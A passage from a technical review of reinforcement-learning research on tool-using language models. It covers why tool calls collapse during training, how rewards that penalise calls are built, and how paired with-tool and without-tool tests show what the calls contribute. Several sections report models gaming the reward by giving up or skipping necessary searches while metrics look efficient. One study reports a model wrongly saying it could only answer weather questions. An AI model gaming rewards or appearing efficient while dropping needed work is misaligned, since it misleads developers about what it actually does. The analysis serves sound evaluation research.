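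To examine why calls rise in one answer-only run and vanish in another, Hu and colleagues varied the SFT examples and held nearly everything else constant. They prepared three sets of 2,000 examples with similar total length, each containing the same 500 tool-free rollouts. The other 1,500 had one call each in the first set, two or three in the second, and four or more in the third. They trained a model on each set, then put all three models through identical RL. The table shows the models' behaviour on the same 6,431 test questions before and after RL. Calls per task is initiation rate multiplied by depth.

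| Calls per tool-using SFT example | Tool-initiation rate | Call depth | Calls per task | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7% to 75.0% | 1.21 to 1.32 | 0.82 to 0.99 | 67.7% |
| Two or three | 58.5% to 20.8% | 3.98 to 3.03 | 2.33 to 0.63 | 67.7% |
| Four or more | 50.6% to 5.4% | 5.59 to 6.32 | 2.83 to 0.34 | 66.2% |

The model that had seen the most calls made 88% fewer of them. The drop was entirely in initiation, since depth increased. Accuracy was almost the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to detect how differently the models work.

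Hu and colleagues suspect that the amount of reasoning before each call explains the difference. The three sets had similar total length, so examples with many calls had less reasoning before each one, an average of 161 tokens compared with 623 in the one-call set. A model trained on the many-call examples learns to call often but with little planning, and its accuracy at the start of RL was 43.5%, compared with 59.3% for the one-call model. RL makes calling more common only while rollouts with a call succeed more often than rollouts without one. When they kept only the many-call examples with the longest reasoning before each call, about a quarter of the data, accuracy after RL improved on all five benchmarks, but initiation did not consistently rise.

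This account also fits the other runs reasonably well. Checking a sum with a calculator rarely does harm, and an upside-down page is hard to read without turning it. The whole picture is often enough to tell which of two people is standing further left, so zooming in mostly adds opportunities for error.

### Calls that no longer parse

In some runs the calls disappear because the model can no longer write them properly. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on tasks that require several tool calls over a conversation. These models use special markers to open and close each call, and another marker to end their turn. Hao and colleagues sorted the outputs into four classes: well-formed calls, ordinary text responses, "polluted" outputs with stray or missing markers, and "collapsed"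 outputs with almost no content.

At the start of training, the outputs of the smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, were a mixture of the two healthy classes. Later, fragments of the call markers appeared in the middle of ordinary sentences. Eventually most outputs consisted of the marker that opens a call followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn. RL had raised the probability of these few tokens so far that the model produced little else. The model's average score on the benchmark it was training for fell from 3.5% to zero.

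Hao and colleagues then tested the collapsed model on a different benchmark, ACEBench, in two formats. In the format used during training, it scored zero, while the original model scored 31.6. In ACEBench's own format, it scored 24.75, close to the original model's 26.0. The collapsed model could therefore still choose a tool and fill in its arguments, but it no longer did so in the training format. This conclusion applies mainly to simple tasks. Both models scored zero on the multi-turn part of ACEBench in its own format, so the test doesn't show how training affected longer sequences of calls.

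SFT caused the opposite problem. A model fine-tuned on correct rollouts scored 16.75 on the training benchmark. It scored zero in ACEBench's format, but 24.1 on the same kind of tasks in the training format. A developer who only looked at logs in the training format would think this model was working and the other one was broken.

If the program counts only the calls it executes, structural collapse produces the same curve as the collapse that Kim and colleagues observed. The reward distinguishes the two, since it rose in one case and fell sharply in the other. A separate count of outputs that don't parse would also distinguish them. A count of attempted calls can be misleading too. In *ParaVT*, a penalty for skipping tools kept the model making calls, but its score for correct formatting stayed low.

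Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, show how much separate counts can add. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples built from tool sequences that had actually run, then tested them on 200 tasks with up to eight turns each. They recorded attempted and successful calls and defined the attempt–success gap as:

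gap = (attempted calls − successful calls) / attempted calls

The table gives averages over tasks. "Fine-tuned on actions" means Ouajdi and colleagues trained the model only on tool calls and final answers, and "fine-tuned on everything" means they also trained it on the reasoning in the examples.

| Model | Attempted calls | Successful calls | Gap | Tasks with a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
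| 4B, reasoning off | 7.11 | 5.64 | 18.87% | 21.0% |
| 4B, reasoning on | 6.37 | 5.99 | 6.11% | 41.0% |
| 4B, fine-tuned on actions | 5.33 | 5.32 | 0.23% | 59.5% |
| 9B, reasoning on | 5.52 | 5.51 | 0.07% | 53.5% |
| 9B, fine-tuned on actions | 4.04 | 4.04 | 0.07% | 86.0% |
| 9B, fine-tuned on everything | 6.68 | 6.68 | 0.05% | 17.5% |

When Ouajdi and colleagues switched on reasoning in the 4B model, attempted calls fell by 10% but successful calls rose by 6%. Someone who logged only attempts would have concluded that the model was using its tools less. Fine-tuning on actions then removed another 1.04 attempts per task, about a third of which had been failures. Failed calls also need to be separated by cause. Without reasoning, the 4B model named a nonexistent tool in 18% of its attempts and made syntax or argument errors in fewer than 1%, so better formatting would have helped it little.

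The last two rows show that a low rate of failed calls is not enough either. Both fine-tuned 9B models made almost no failed calls, yet one gave a final answer on 86% of tasks and the other on 17.5%. The second model averaged 6.68 calls with a limit of eight turns, so it may often have run out of turns while still making calls. A final answer can also be wrong. By a strict test that compared the numbers in each answer with the reference, the two models got 8.25% and 6.35% right, a difference within the margin of error.

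### Collapse without a change in calls

Call counts can also stay level while a run is heading for failure. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train four models to answer questions with a search engine. All four collapsed within 300 steps, with the reward dropping to zero. GRPO should raise the probability that a model assigns to its own correct responses, but long before the collapse this probability stagnated. It then declined between about steps 60 and 120, while the reward was still rising, and finally plunged. Deng and colleagues call the failure to rise "lazy likelihood displacement".

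The model collapsed because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. As training progressed, a growing share of failed attempts, about 60% by step 140, began with a search that returned the same documents as a successful one. The model had learned to search well but failed at a later stage, so the updates kept lowering the probability of good queries. This made its outputs more erratic, which led to larger and less stable updates, until it produced nonsense.

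The share of valid searches and the length of responses stayed nearly constant before the collapse, so a developer watching only those two metrics would have had no warning. Entropy rose sharply beforehand, and the probability of correct responses gave an even earlier signal.

Deng and colleagues prevented the collapse with a penalty on updates that wrongly lower a response's probability. One of the stabilised models, Qwen2.5-3B-Base, still tended to search only once per question. They then relaxed the penalty for final-answer tokens to discourage the model from answering too soon. The model's average score rose from 0.360 to 0.440. Nearly all of the gain came from questions that require several facts, where the score rose from 0.240 to 0.372. On simpler questions it rose only from 0.520 to 0.530. This is fairly good evidence that the model searched only once because its tool use had been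 suppressed. However, the evidence comes from the second training run, because a log of the first would have shown only a steady average of about one search per question.

### The missing comparison

A training log also covers a changing and selective set of tasks. Some RL methods discard every question on which all attempts succeed or all fail, since these provide no signal. In one of Xu and Wang's runs, this removed 60.7% of the groups of attempts. If the program computes call counts after this step, questions leave the log as the model masters them, and the average number of calls can change even if the number on each question does not. Results from the log also may not carry over to other tasks. In Hu and colleagues' run with the most calls per SFT example, call depth in the log fluctuated between 2.3 and 3.5, but the final checkpoint averaged 6.32 on the test suite.

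Developers can fix these problems by testing saved checkpoints on the same set of tasks, but they still would not know what would have happened if the model had acted differently. For *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), two researchers reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases in which a model had a zoom tool, did not use it and answered wrongly. They judged that the model should have called the tool in 82 of them. A log would show zero calls and zero reward for all 100. Even if the researchers were right, a call might not have led to the correct answer. Checking this requires giving the same checkpoint the same question under different conditions.

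## Experiments that reward fewer tool calls

Most of the training runs described so far did not penalise tool calls, yet calls still disappeared in some of them. Other developers reward models for making fewer calls, because each call costs money and takes time. A fall in calls is then weak evidence of efficiency, by Goodhart's law, so researchers have to check separately what the model lost.

### OTC-PO

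*Acting Less is Reasoning More* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC-PO), which several later papers use as a baseline. OTC-PO assumes that each model needs some minimum number of tool calls to answer a given question correctly. This number isn't known in advance, so OTC-PO estimates it during training. The model attempts each question several times, and the estimate is the fewest calls used in any correct attempt so far.

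The reward is a product:

reward = correctness (1 or 0) × tool factor

For a rollout with m calls on a question with an estimated minimum of n, the tool factor is sin(πm / (m + n)) if n is at least 1, which peaks at m = n. If n is 1, a correct rollout scores 1 with one call, 0.87 with two and 0.59 with four. If n is 0, the tool factor is cos(πm / (2m + c)), where c is the limit on calls, which was 4 in the search experiments. A correct rollout then scores 1 with no calls, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.50 with four. A wrong answer scores zero regardless of the number of calls.

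Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two terms, and found that the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. For example, suppose that a model has no chance of answering a question correctly without searching and a 25% chance with two searches, and that two searches give a tool factor of 0.71. If the terms are added, searching gives an average reward of 0.71 + 0.25 = 0.96, while giving up at once gives 1, so training teaches the model to give up. If they are multiplied, searching gives an average of 0.71 × 0.25 = 0.18 and giving up gives 0.

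Estimating the minimum number of calls requires several attempts at the same question, which GRPO provides. Wang and colleagues also used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older RL method that in their set-up makes only one attempt at each question per update. The PPO version therefore has no estimated minimum and applies the cosine curve to every question, so a correct answer with fewer calls always earns a higher reward.

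### What OTC-PO cost in accuracy

For search tasks, the table shows the change from Search-R1 to OTC-PO on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of factual questions. Search-R1 trains a model to use a search engine and rewards only correct answers. Exact match is the share of answers that match the reference answer. Tool productivity is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of tool calls over the test set.

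| Model and RL method | Calls per task | Exact match | Tool productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.28 to 1.04 | 0.449 to 0.446 | 0.136 to 0.429 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.70 to 0.99 | 0.399 to 0.444 | 0.235 to 0.448 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 1.74 to 1.01 | 0.403 to 0.355 | 0.232 to 0.351 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 1.43 to 1.01 | 0.404 to 0.444 | 0.283 to 0.440 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for rewarding fewer calls. The model dropped 68% of its searches and scored almost as well, so most of the dropped searches must have been redundant. The remaining searches were still useful, since a 7B model trained with RL but without search scored only 0.270. On all five other question sets outside the training data, the 7B model trained with PPO scored higher than its Search-R1 counterpart while making between a third and a half as many calls.

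Some of the reduction in tool calls may come from the prompt. Wang and colleagues changed Search-R1's instructions to tell the model to search only when it lacked knowledge and to make every search count. They don't report the effect of the new wording on its own.

The 3B model trained with PPO did much worse. Its tool productivity rose by 51%, but its exact match fell by 4.8 points. On the five other question sets, it scored lower than Search-R1 on four and the same on the fifth. The reward allows this trade because a correct answer scores 0.71 after two searches and 0.87 after one. Dropping the second search therefore increases the average reward as long as the model keeps more than 82% of its accuracy, and the 3B model kept 88%. Wang and colleagues' theoretical argument that their reward preserves accuracy applies to an ideal policy that answers every question correctly, and no model in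 the table is close to that.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, since the 3B model trained with GRPO improved on both measures. The GRPO reward penalizes searches less when a question seems to need one. If the estimated minimum is one search, the first search doesn't reduce the reward, and a second reduces it by 13%. The table also gives only one result for each combination, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

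### Tool productivity

Wang and colleagues propose tool productivity as a more informative measure than accuracy alone. Dividing both parts by the number of tasks gives an equivalent form:

tool productivity = accuracy / calls per task

The ratio of accuracy to tool calls rises whenever calls fall by a larger proportion than accuracy does. In the 3B case, accuracy fell by 12% and calls by 42%, enough to produce the reported 51% gain.

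As calls approach zero, tool productivity grows without limit, provided that the model still gets something right. For example, the 7B model without search answers 270 of every 1,000 NQ questions correctly. If it made ten pointless searches over those questions, its productivity would be 27, about 63 times that of the best case in the table, but it would answer 176 fewer questions correctly. With no searches, the formula divides by zero. The measure counts every correct answer as a result of tool use, including those that the model would have got right from memory, so a model that has almost stopped using its tools looks extremely productive.

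The same problem can affect comparisons between real models. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for the share of its calls that make its later reasoning less uncertain. The resulting model averaged 38.8% exact match on three sets of multi-step questions, with 2.24 calls per task. The paper cites 26.9% with 1.05 calls for the GRPO version of OTC-PO. Tool productivity is 0.17 for the first model and 0.26 for the second, even though the second model's exact match is 12 points lower. The two models had different training recipes, so this doesn't settle which reward is better, but a developer who selected on productivity would have picked the less accurate model.

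The number of calls saved per correct answer lost is more informative. Per 1,000 NQ questions, the 7B model trained with PPO saved 2,242 calls and lost three correct answers, or about 750 calls per lost answer. The 3B model saved 728 calls and lost 48 correct answers, or about 15 calls per lost answer. The second trade might be acceptable in some applications, but it is not an efficiency gain.

### Does heavy tool use stunt reasoning?

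Besides citing cost, Wang and colleagues argue for discouraging tool calls because a model that relies on tools for its thinking misses opportunities to develop its own reasoning. They call this "cognitive offloading", a term from psychology for people's reliance on external aids instead of their own minds. They therefore see minimising tool calls as a way to maximise the model's internal reasoning.

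The OTC-PO paper gives fairly thin evidence that heavy tool use weakens a model's reasoning. It shows a question on which Search-R1 searches repeatedly, while a model trained with OTC-PO answers it from memory. It also reports that under Search-R1 the 7B model searches more than the 3B model, although it presumably knows more, and concludes that larger models over-rely on tools unless something penalises the calls. The 7B model makes many more calls than the 3B model with PPO (3.28 against 1.74), but only slightly more with GRPO (1.70 against 1.43). Neither observation shows that heavy tool use weakened the model's reasoning. If accuracy holds while calls fall, the dropped calls were redundant, but the model may reason no better than before.

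In *AdaTIR*, Fang and Sun (2026) ran a more direct test. They trained models to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter, using a reward that penalises calls on easier problems, and then refused every call during testing. Their model beat an ordinary GRPO model by 4.8 percentage points on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. This fits the offloading argument, but the refusals themselves could also explain the gap. A model that tried to run code was told that its budget was exhausted. The GRPO model had learned to call the interpreter more often, so these messages may have disrupted it more, even if its reasoning was just as good.

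### CARE-PO's fixed budget

OTC-PO estimates the minimum number of tool calls for each question from the model's own rollouts, so the estimate falls as the rollouts use fewer calls. If the model guesses an answer correctly once without searching, the minimum for that question drops to zero, and a later correct answer that took one search scores 0.87 instead of 1. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) criticise this shifting minimum in *CARE-PO* and replace it with a budget fixed for each task before training.

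Each training task comes with a successful rollout from a public dataset. A judge, another language model, cuts this rollout down to the steps the answer depends on, and a second prompt checks the result. The number of steps left is the budget, and the facts those steps had to find form a checklist. For the 300 training tasks, the original rollouts made 7 to 12 calls, the budgets ranged from 3 to 5, and the checklists held two or three facts.

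CARE-PO then calculates a cost for each new rollout:

cost = charged calls / budget + share of the checklist not found

An exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice. The reward for a correct answer is 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − cost)), where γ controls how sharply the reward responds to cost. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, this reward stays between 0.5 and 1.5.

On a task with a budget of four calls and γ set to 1, a correct answer that finds everything in four calls has a cost of 1, so its reward is 1. Finding everything in three calls earns 1.12, and in eight calls 0.62. A correct guess without any calls finds nothing on the checklist, so its cost is also 1 and it earns the same reward as the four-call rollout. Guessing correctly therefore still beats a thorough rollout that goes over budget, but no longer beats one that stays within it. A wrong answer earns partial credit for the facts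 it found, though always less than a correct one, and a wrong answer without any calls earns nothing.

The known successful rollout also guards against the model ceasing to call tools. If all eight attempts at a task make no calls and fail, ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from the group, so nothing pushes the model back towards its tools. Ye and colleagues therefore add the successful rollout to each group, which in this case gives each failure an advantage of about −0.35 and the successful rollout +2.83. In most groups this long rollout scores below average, and the program then sets its advantage to zero so that the model doesn't learn to avoid it.

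Ye and colleagues also added a low-effort or high-effort tag to some training prompts and penalised each tool call more heavily under the low-effort tag. This lets users choose between two behaviours of the same trained model.

### Which calls disappeared

The main test was GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require searching, reading files and running code. Ye and colleagues ran its 165 questions three times. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on GAIA and its success on 2Wiki, a set of questions that each require combining several facts from Wikipedia.

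| Qwen3.5-9B | Calls per task, GAIA | Success, GAIA | Success, 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.26 | 40.2% | 75.8% |
| OTC-PO | 5.01 | 40.6% | 70.6% |
| CARE-PO, low effort | 3.42 | 39.8% | 63.2% |
| CARE-PO, high effort | 4.44 | 43.8% | 70.4% |

At low effort, the trained model made 59% fewer tool calls on GAIA with almost the same success rate. Most of this effect came from training. When Ye and colleagues gave the untrained model the low-effort tag, calls fell only to 7.01 and the success rate dropped to 37.0%.

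The judge labelled every call the model made before and after training as a repeat, redundant or necessary. Repeats duplicated an earlier call and got the same result. Redundant calls added nothing new, for instance because they reconfirmed a fact or split one lookup into several. Of the calls that disappeared at low effort, 58% were repeats, 20% were redundant and 21% were necessary (95% interval 15.5% to 28.0%).

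The judge considered 39% of the untrained model's calls necessary, or about 3.2 per question. Training removed 4.84 calls per question, and 21% of those, about one call, were necessary. The model therefore lost nearly a third of its necessary calls and about three-quarters of its removable ones, so the training was selective, but far from perfectly so.

A mechanical test for near-duplicates matched the judge's labels on almost all the calls the test flagged, but it can't check the "necessary" label. The labels are also uncertain because a call can be necessary on one route to an answer and superfluous on another.

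Success held up despite these losses, perhaps because the model got stuck less often. Before training, 15.6% of its rollouts reached the limit of 20 calls, often while repeating the same search, and nearly all of those ended in a wrong answer. At low effort, only 1.4% reached the limit. The calls saved in such rollouts account for 58.5% of the total reduction. Much of the saving therefore came from failing sooner, which saves money but is little evidence of how the model handles questions it can answer.

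### Losses on held-out questions

Ye and colleagues then tested the models on four sets of multi-step questions, including 2Wiki. The 9B model got worse on all four at both effort settings. At low effort, its success fell by 12.6 points on 2Wiki. On Bamboogle, whose questions each require two separate facts, success fell from more than 60% to about 43%, and the model averaged only half a call per question.

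Ye and colleagues explain that most of these questions need only two steps, so few calls can be removed before necessary ones are lost. The 9B model also had the largest reduction in calls. At low effort, it made 23% as many calls on these questions as before training, compared with 35% for the 27B model and 48% for the 4B model. Neither of the other two models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. This pattern suggests that the 9B checkpoint, which looked efficient on GAIA, was probably skipping searches it needed on these shorter questions.

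In Ye and colleagues' own implementation of the OTC-PO baseline, the 27B model's tool calls fell to 0.01 per rollout after step 300. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, the model again stopped calling tools altogether and its success on the training tasks also fell, so it had not learned to do the tasks without tools. This collapse didn't happen with OTC-PO at 4B or 9B, or with CARE-PO at any size. In the long 27B run, CARE-PO levelled off at about three calls per rollout.

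It isn't clear which part of CARE-PO accounts for its results. It differs from OTC-PO in its budget, its penalty for missing evidence and its floor. Ye and colleagues didn't test the floor separately, but they did test the evidence penalty on GAIA. Without the penalty, the 9B model made more calls (4.00 instead of 3.42) and its success rate was almost unchanged. The additional calls were all in rollouts that ended in a wrong answer. The penalty seems to have shortened failed attempts, and there is no sign that it protected useful searches.

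### Penalties that depend on the group

GRPO makes the strength of any penalty hard to control, because it divides the rewards by their spread within the group. Suppose all five attempts at a question are correct, only one makes a tool call, and the penalty for a call is 0.01. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, which gives advantages of +0.5 for the four attempts without a call and −2 for the fifth. A penalty of 0.3 would give the same advantages. But if three of the five attempts are wrong, a penalty of 0.01 makes almost no difference.

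Fang and Sun focus on the first situation, which they call "sign reversal" because training pushes the model away from a correct answer. AdaTIR calculates separate advantages for correctness and for calls, then limits the call advantage so that it can't outweigh the correctness advantage. It also penalises calls only in correct rollouts on easy tasks. But a task counts as easy if more than 20% of attempts succeed, so the penalty still applies to problems that the model gets wrong three times out of four.

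On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the 7B model made 0.83 calls per problem when trained with ordinary GRPO and 0.02 when trained with AdaTIR, while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024, a maths competition, calls fell only from 2.02 to 1.45, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. A model that has learned to save its calls for hard problems should behave like this. However, accuracy on another competition, AMC 2023, fell from 74.7% to 72.3%.

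Fang and Sun also claim that OTC-PO loses accuracy, citing a 14.2% relative drop on AIME 2025. The score fell from 23.3% to 20.0% on a 30-problem exam, or from seven correct answers to six. The standard error of a score of seven out of thirty is about eight percentage points, so this difference is not evidence of lost accuracy. The gain they contrast it with, AdaTIR's rise from 26.7% to 33.3% on AIME 2024, is two more correct answers and is also too small to be evidence of a change. Their main experiments, including the AIME 2024 result for the 7B model, are more reliable because they average 16 attempts at each problem.

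In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) focus more on mixed groups, where differences in correctness outweigh a mild penalty on tool calls. Raising the penalty to compensate would suppress calls that hard tasks need. Their method, Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), also calculates two advantages, but compares the number of calls only among correct attempts. Suppose three of five attempts are correct, with zero, one and three calls. Their efficiency scores, calculated as 1/(calls + 1), are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which give advantages of +1.34, −0.27 and −1.07. The two wrong attempts get no efficiency advantage, so the model can't gain by failing with fewer calls.

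HDPO can still reverse the sign of a correct attempt's advantage. In this example, each correct attempt also has an advantage of +0.82 for correctness. If correctness and efficiency had equal weight, the correct attempt with three calls would have a combined advantage of −0.25, and training would discourage it. A lower weight on efficiency would avoid this.

Yan and colleagues report that tool use fell from 98% under standard GRPO to 2% under HDPO, while accuracy rose. If the accuracy figures are representative, nearly all of the earlier calls were unnecessary on those benchmarks. But a benchmark on which 2% tool use is enough can't test whether the model still calls a tool when it must.

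### Tool-free attempts and missing evidence

Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), described by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *Learning When Not to Act*, also gathers evidence during training about whether a question needs a tool. The model attempts each question 16 times, at least two of them without access to tools. If a tool-free attempt succeeds, correct attempts that made tool calls lose some of their reward. If only attempts with calls succeed, they are compared with the one that made the fewest calls, which keeps its full reward.

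The penalty also depends on how many of the 16 attempts succeed. If 14 do, one unnecessary call reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0.45. If only two do, the reward is still 0.92, so the model can keep experimenting with its tools on questions it rarely gets right.

Compared with GRPO, EAPO reduced calls by 18% and raised average performance by 7% for the 7B model. All of the reduction came from knowledge questions, where calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per task, while calls on maths tasks stayed at about one. EAPO left many unnecessary calls, most clearly on GSM8K. Before training, the model answered 90.2% of those problems correctly without tools. After EAPO it scored 92.0% but still made 1.01 calls per problem, compared with 0.02 for AdaTIR's model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain mostly hard problems, and call for a test set that ranges from easy to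 hard.

*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts OTC-PO's tool factor for models that check scientific claims against tables and figures. The adapted factor is zero for a rollout without tool calls if every correct attempt at the same claim used a tool. This gives little protection against suppressed tool use, because such a rollout has already failed to give a valid correct answer and can lose only a bonus of at most 0.1 for correct formatting.

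With the whole factor included, calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, and accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.2% on one benchmark and from 73.5% to 78.6% on another. Zhou and colleagues ran this comparison with a prompt that encouraged tool use, which makes the drop in calls more convincing.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often the model obtained the evidence a claim depended on. The trained model did so in 90.0% of cases, compared with 83.3% for the original model with the same tools. This metric nearly measures whether the model still does the work its tools are for. But they didn't report it for the model trained without the tool factor, so we can't tell whether the calls that disappeared had been providing useful evidence.

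### Measurements that separate efficiency from lost work

A score that combines accuracy and calls can always hide a loss. Ye and colleagues report one that, unlike tool productivity, stays finite:

score = success rate × (1 − calls per task / 20)

For the 9B model on 2Wiki, OTC-PO raised this score from 0.544 to 0.627 while success fell by 5.2 points. Ye and colleagues calculate that one saved call counts for as much as 2.4 points of success around their low-effort result on GAIA. They sensibly base their main conclusions on success and the number of calls separately.

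Separate averages are better, but gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. In OTC-PO's best case, exact match fell by only 0.3 points, yet 6.9% of the questions went from right to wrong and 6.5% from wrong to right. Two training runs with the same reward would also disagree on some questions, so a developer needs to compare two such runs to know how many of the losses the reward caused. Wang and colleagues also report that the model reached the same result as Search-R1 with fewer calls on 86.2% of the questions. Both models were right on only about 38% of all questions, so both must have been wrong on more than half of that 86.2%.

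Comparing tool calls only on questions that the model answers correctly both before and after training is more convincing. On GAIA, the 9B model answered 37 questions correctly in all three runs both before and after training, and its calls on these questions fell by 57.5% at low effort. This is the clearest evidence of an efficiency gain in any of these papers. However, this comparison can't detect cases where the model stopped doing necessary work, because it excludes any question that the model now fails.

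To detect whether a model has stopped doing necessary work, developers need tasks on which it originally made few unnecessary calls, and an assessment of what the removed calls did. Ye and colleagues have both. They also checked whether the number of calls still depended on the question, and found that it rose by 0.22 for each additional call the untrained model made. This rules out a model that makes the same few calls on every question, but not one that stops slightly too early on most of them. On GAIA, the main warning was that 21% of the removed calls had been necessary, and the 12.6-point drop on 2Wiki suggests that developers should have taken it seriously.

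## The same checkpoint with and without tools

Developers can measure what a model's tool calls contribute by testing one checkpoint twice on the same questions. In the tool-available run, the prompt describes the tools and the model may call them or answer directly. In the tool-free run, the developers remove the descriptions, so the model has to answer without tools. Everything else stays the same, including the sampling settings and the grading. Developers can then compare the two results for each question to see whether the model called a tool on a question it would have got right anyway. They can't learn this by comparing the checkpoint with a model trained with tools banned, because the two models' training differs.

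*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* bases its MED (Measure–Explain–Diagnose) method on this paired design. MED's tool-free run leaves the tool out of the prompt. When the researchers described a zoom tool to Qwen3-VL-8B but blocked its use, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 40.0%, compared with 53.0% when the prompt mentioned no tool. For the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 42.6% and 48.4%. Blocking calls therefore makes the tool look more useful than it is. Fang and Sun's test of cognitive offloading has this weakness because it refused every call.

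### Gains and harms

The basic measurement is a difference between two accuracies:

gap = tool-available accuracy − tool-free accuracy

A gap of zero can hide a lot, since a tool may rescue some answers and spoil others. MED therefore sorts the questions by whether the model solves them alone, and then by whether it makes a call when it can. Questions with the same result in both runs cancel out of the gap, which leaves four kinds of changed answer:

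- Call gain: wrong alone, right after a call.
- No-call gain: wrong alone, right with tools available although the model made no call.
- Call harm: right alone, wrong after a call.
- No-call harm: right alone, wrong with tools available although the model made no call.

gap = call gain + no-call gain − call harm − no-call harm

The no-call terms may look odd, but a tool description changes the prompt and can change the answer even if the model ignores the tool. Each term is the product of three factors, which MED calls mass, policy and quality. For call gain, they are:

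call gain = P(fails alone) × P(call, given that it fails alone) × P(right, given that it fails alone and calls)

Mass is the share of questions in the group, policy is how often the model calls (or doesn't call) a tool on those questions, and quality is how often the result then changes. For the two harm terms, a higher quality is worse because it is the share of correct answers that become wrong.

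Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks alone and fails 40. With tools available, it makes a call on half of the tasks in each group. Of the tasks it fails alone, it now solves 50% of those where it makes a call and 10% of those where it doesn't. Of the tasks it solves alone, it now fails 10%, whether or not it makes a call. Call gain is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, or ten tasks. Two fine-tuned versions, A and B, keep all these success rates but make calls on only 30 tasks.

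| | Before | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls on the 60 tasks solved alone | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Calls on the 40 tasks failed alone | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Tasks with a call | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Call gain | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| No-call gain | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Call harm | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No-call harm | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Correct with tools available | 66 | 66 | 62 |

A training log would show the same tool-initiation rate for A and B. A made an efficiency gain, while B lost four correct answers.

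### Where the missing calls were

The initiation rate is a weighted average over the two groups:

initiation = P(solves alone) × P(call, given that it solves alone) + P(fails alone) × P(call, given that it fails alone)

If most of the missing calls were on tasks the model solves without tools, the fall in calls suggests that the model has become more efficient. If they were on tasks it fails without tools, the model may be suppressing useful calls. Each call dropped on those tasks lowers the number of correct answers, on average, by the difference between the success rates with and without a call. In the example this is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so B loses an average of four correct answers from the ten calls it dropped there.

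Initiation can also fall because the model needs the tool less often, even if neither calling habit changes. If A learned to solve alone 30 of the 40 tasks it had failed without the tool, and still called the tool on one in six of the tasks it solves alone and half of those it fails, it would call the tool on 20 tasks instead of 30.

Reading rollouts is a poor substitute for this comparison, because a tool call can look necessary even when the model could have answered without it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) reports that multimodal agents often stayed close to their normal accuracy when their tools were disabled. Even among rollouts where a tool call contributed to the answer, most were on questions that the agent also solved without tools.

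The favourable half of the rule needs a check for no-call harm, which can be very large. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested six models on 500 easy factual questions, first without a tool and then with a related tool that couldn't answer them. Overall accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 39 of the 500 trials. It lost 380 previously correct answers, at least 341 of them without calling the tool. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer without a tool, but with a weather-lookup tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

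The effect varies greatly between models. GPT-OSS 20B lost about one point and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing. Adding a sentence about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%, so much of the lost knowledge was still accessible. But a developer who counted only the tool calls on questions the model can solve alone would have called Flash-Lite efficient.

### Does "fails alone" mean "needs the tool"?

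A single tool-free run can misclassify whether a task needs a tool, because the model may fail by bad luck or guess correctly. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, ran each question ten times without tools and counted the tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. They found that models with similar call rates can differ in how many necessary calls they skip. On 4,000 arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B called a calculator on 18% and Llama-3.1-8B on 19%, but Qwen3-4B skipped 581 necessary calls and Llama-3.1-8B skipped 1,204.

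Under this strict definition, a model that solves a problem nine times out of ten without the calculator still counts as needing it, though skipping the call would usually do no harm. Developers could instead record the success rate over the ten attempts and check whether the model has stopped calling the calculator on problems where that rate is low.

A tool may not help even where the model reliably fails. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) add a third run to the paired design, requiring the model to use the tool. They tested GPT-OSS-120B on 500 requests to describe people, places and other entities, and sorted its answers into three bands for factual accuracy. Without a search, 350 answers fell in the low or middle band. When the model had to search, 154 of these moved to a higher band, 188 stayed in the same one and eight moved to a lower one. The middle band runs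 from 0.1 to 0.9, so it hides some smaller improvements, but searching clearly failed to fix many of the answers that needed help. It also lowered 48 of the 150 answers that were in the top band without it.

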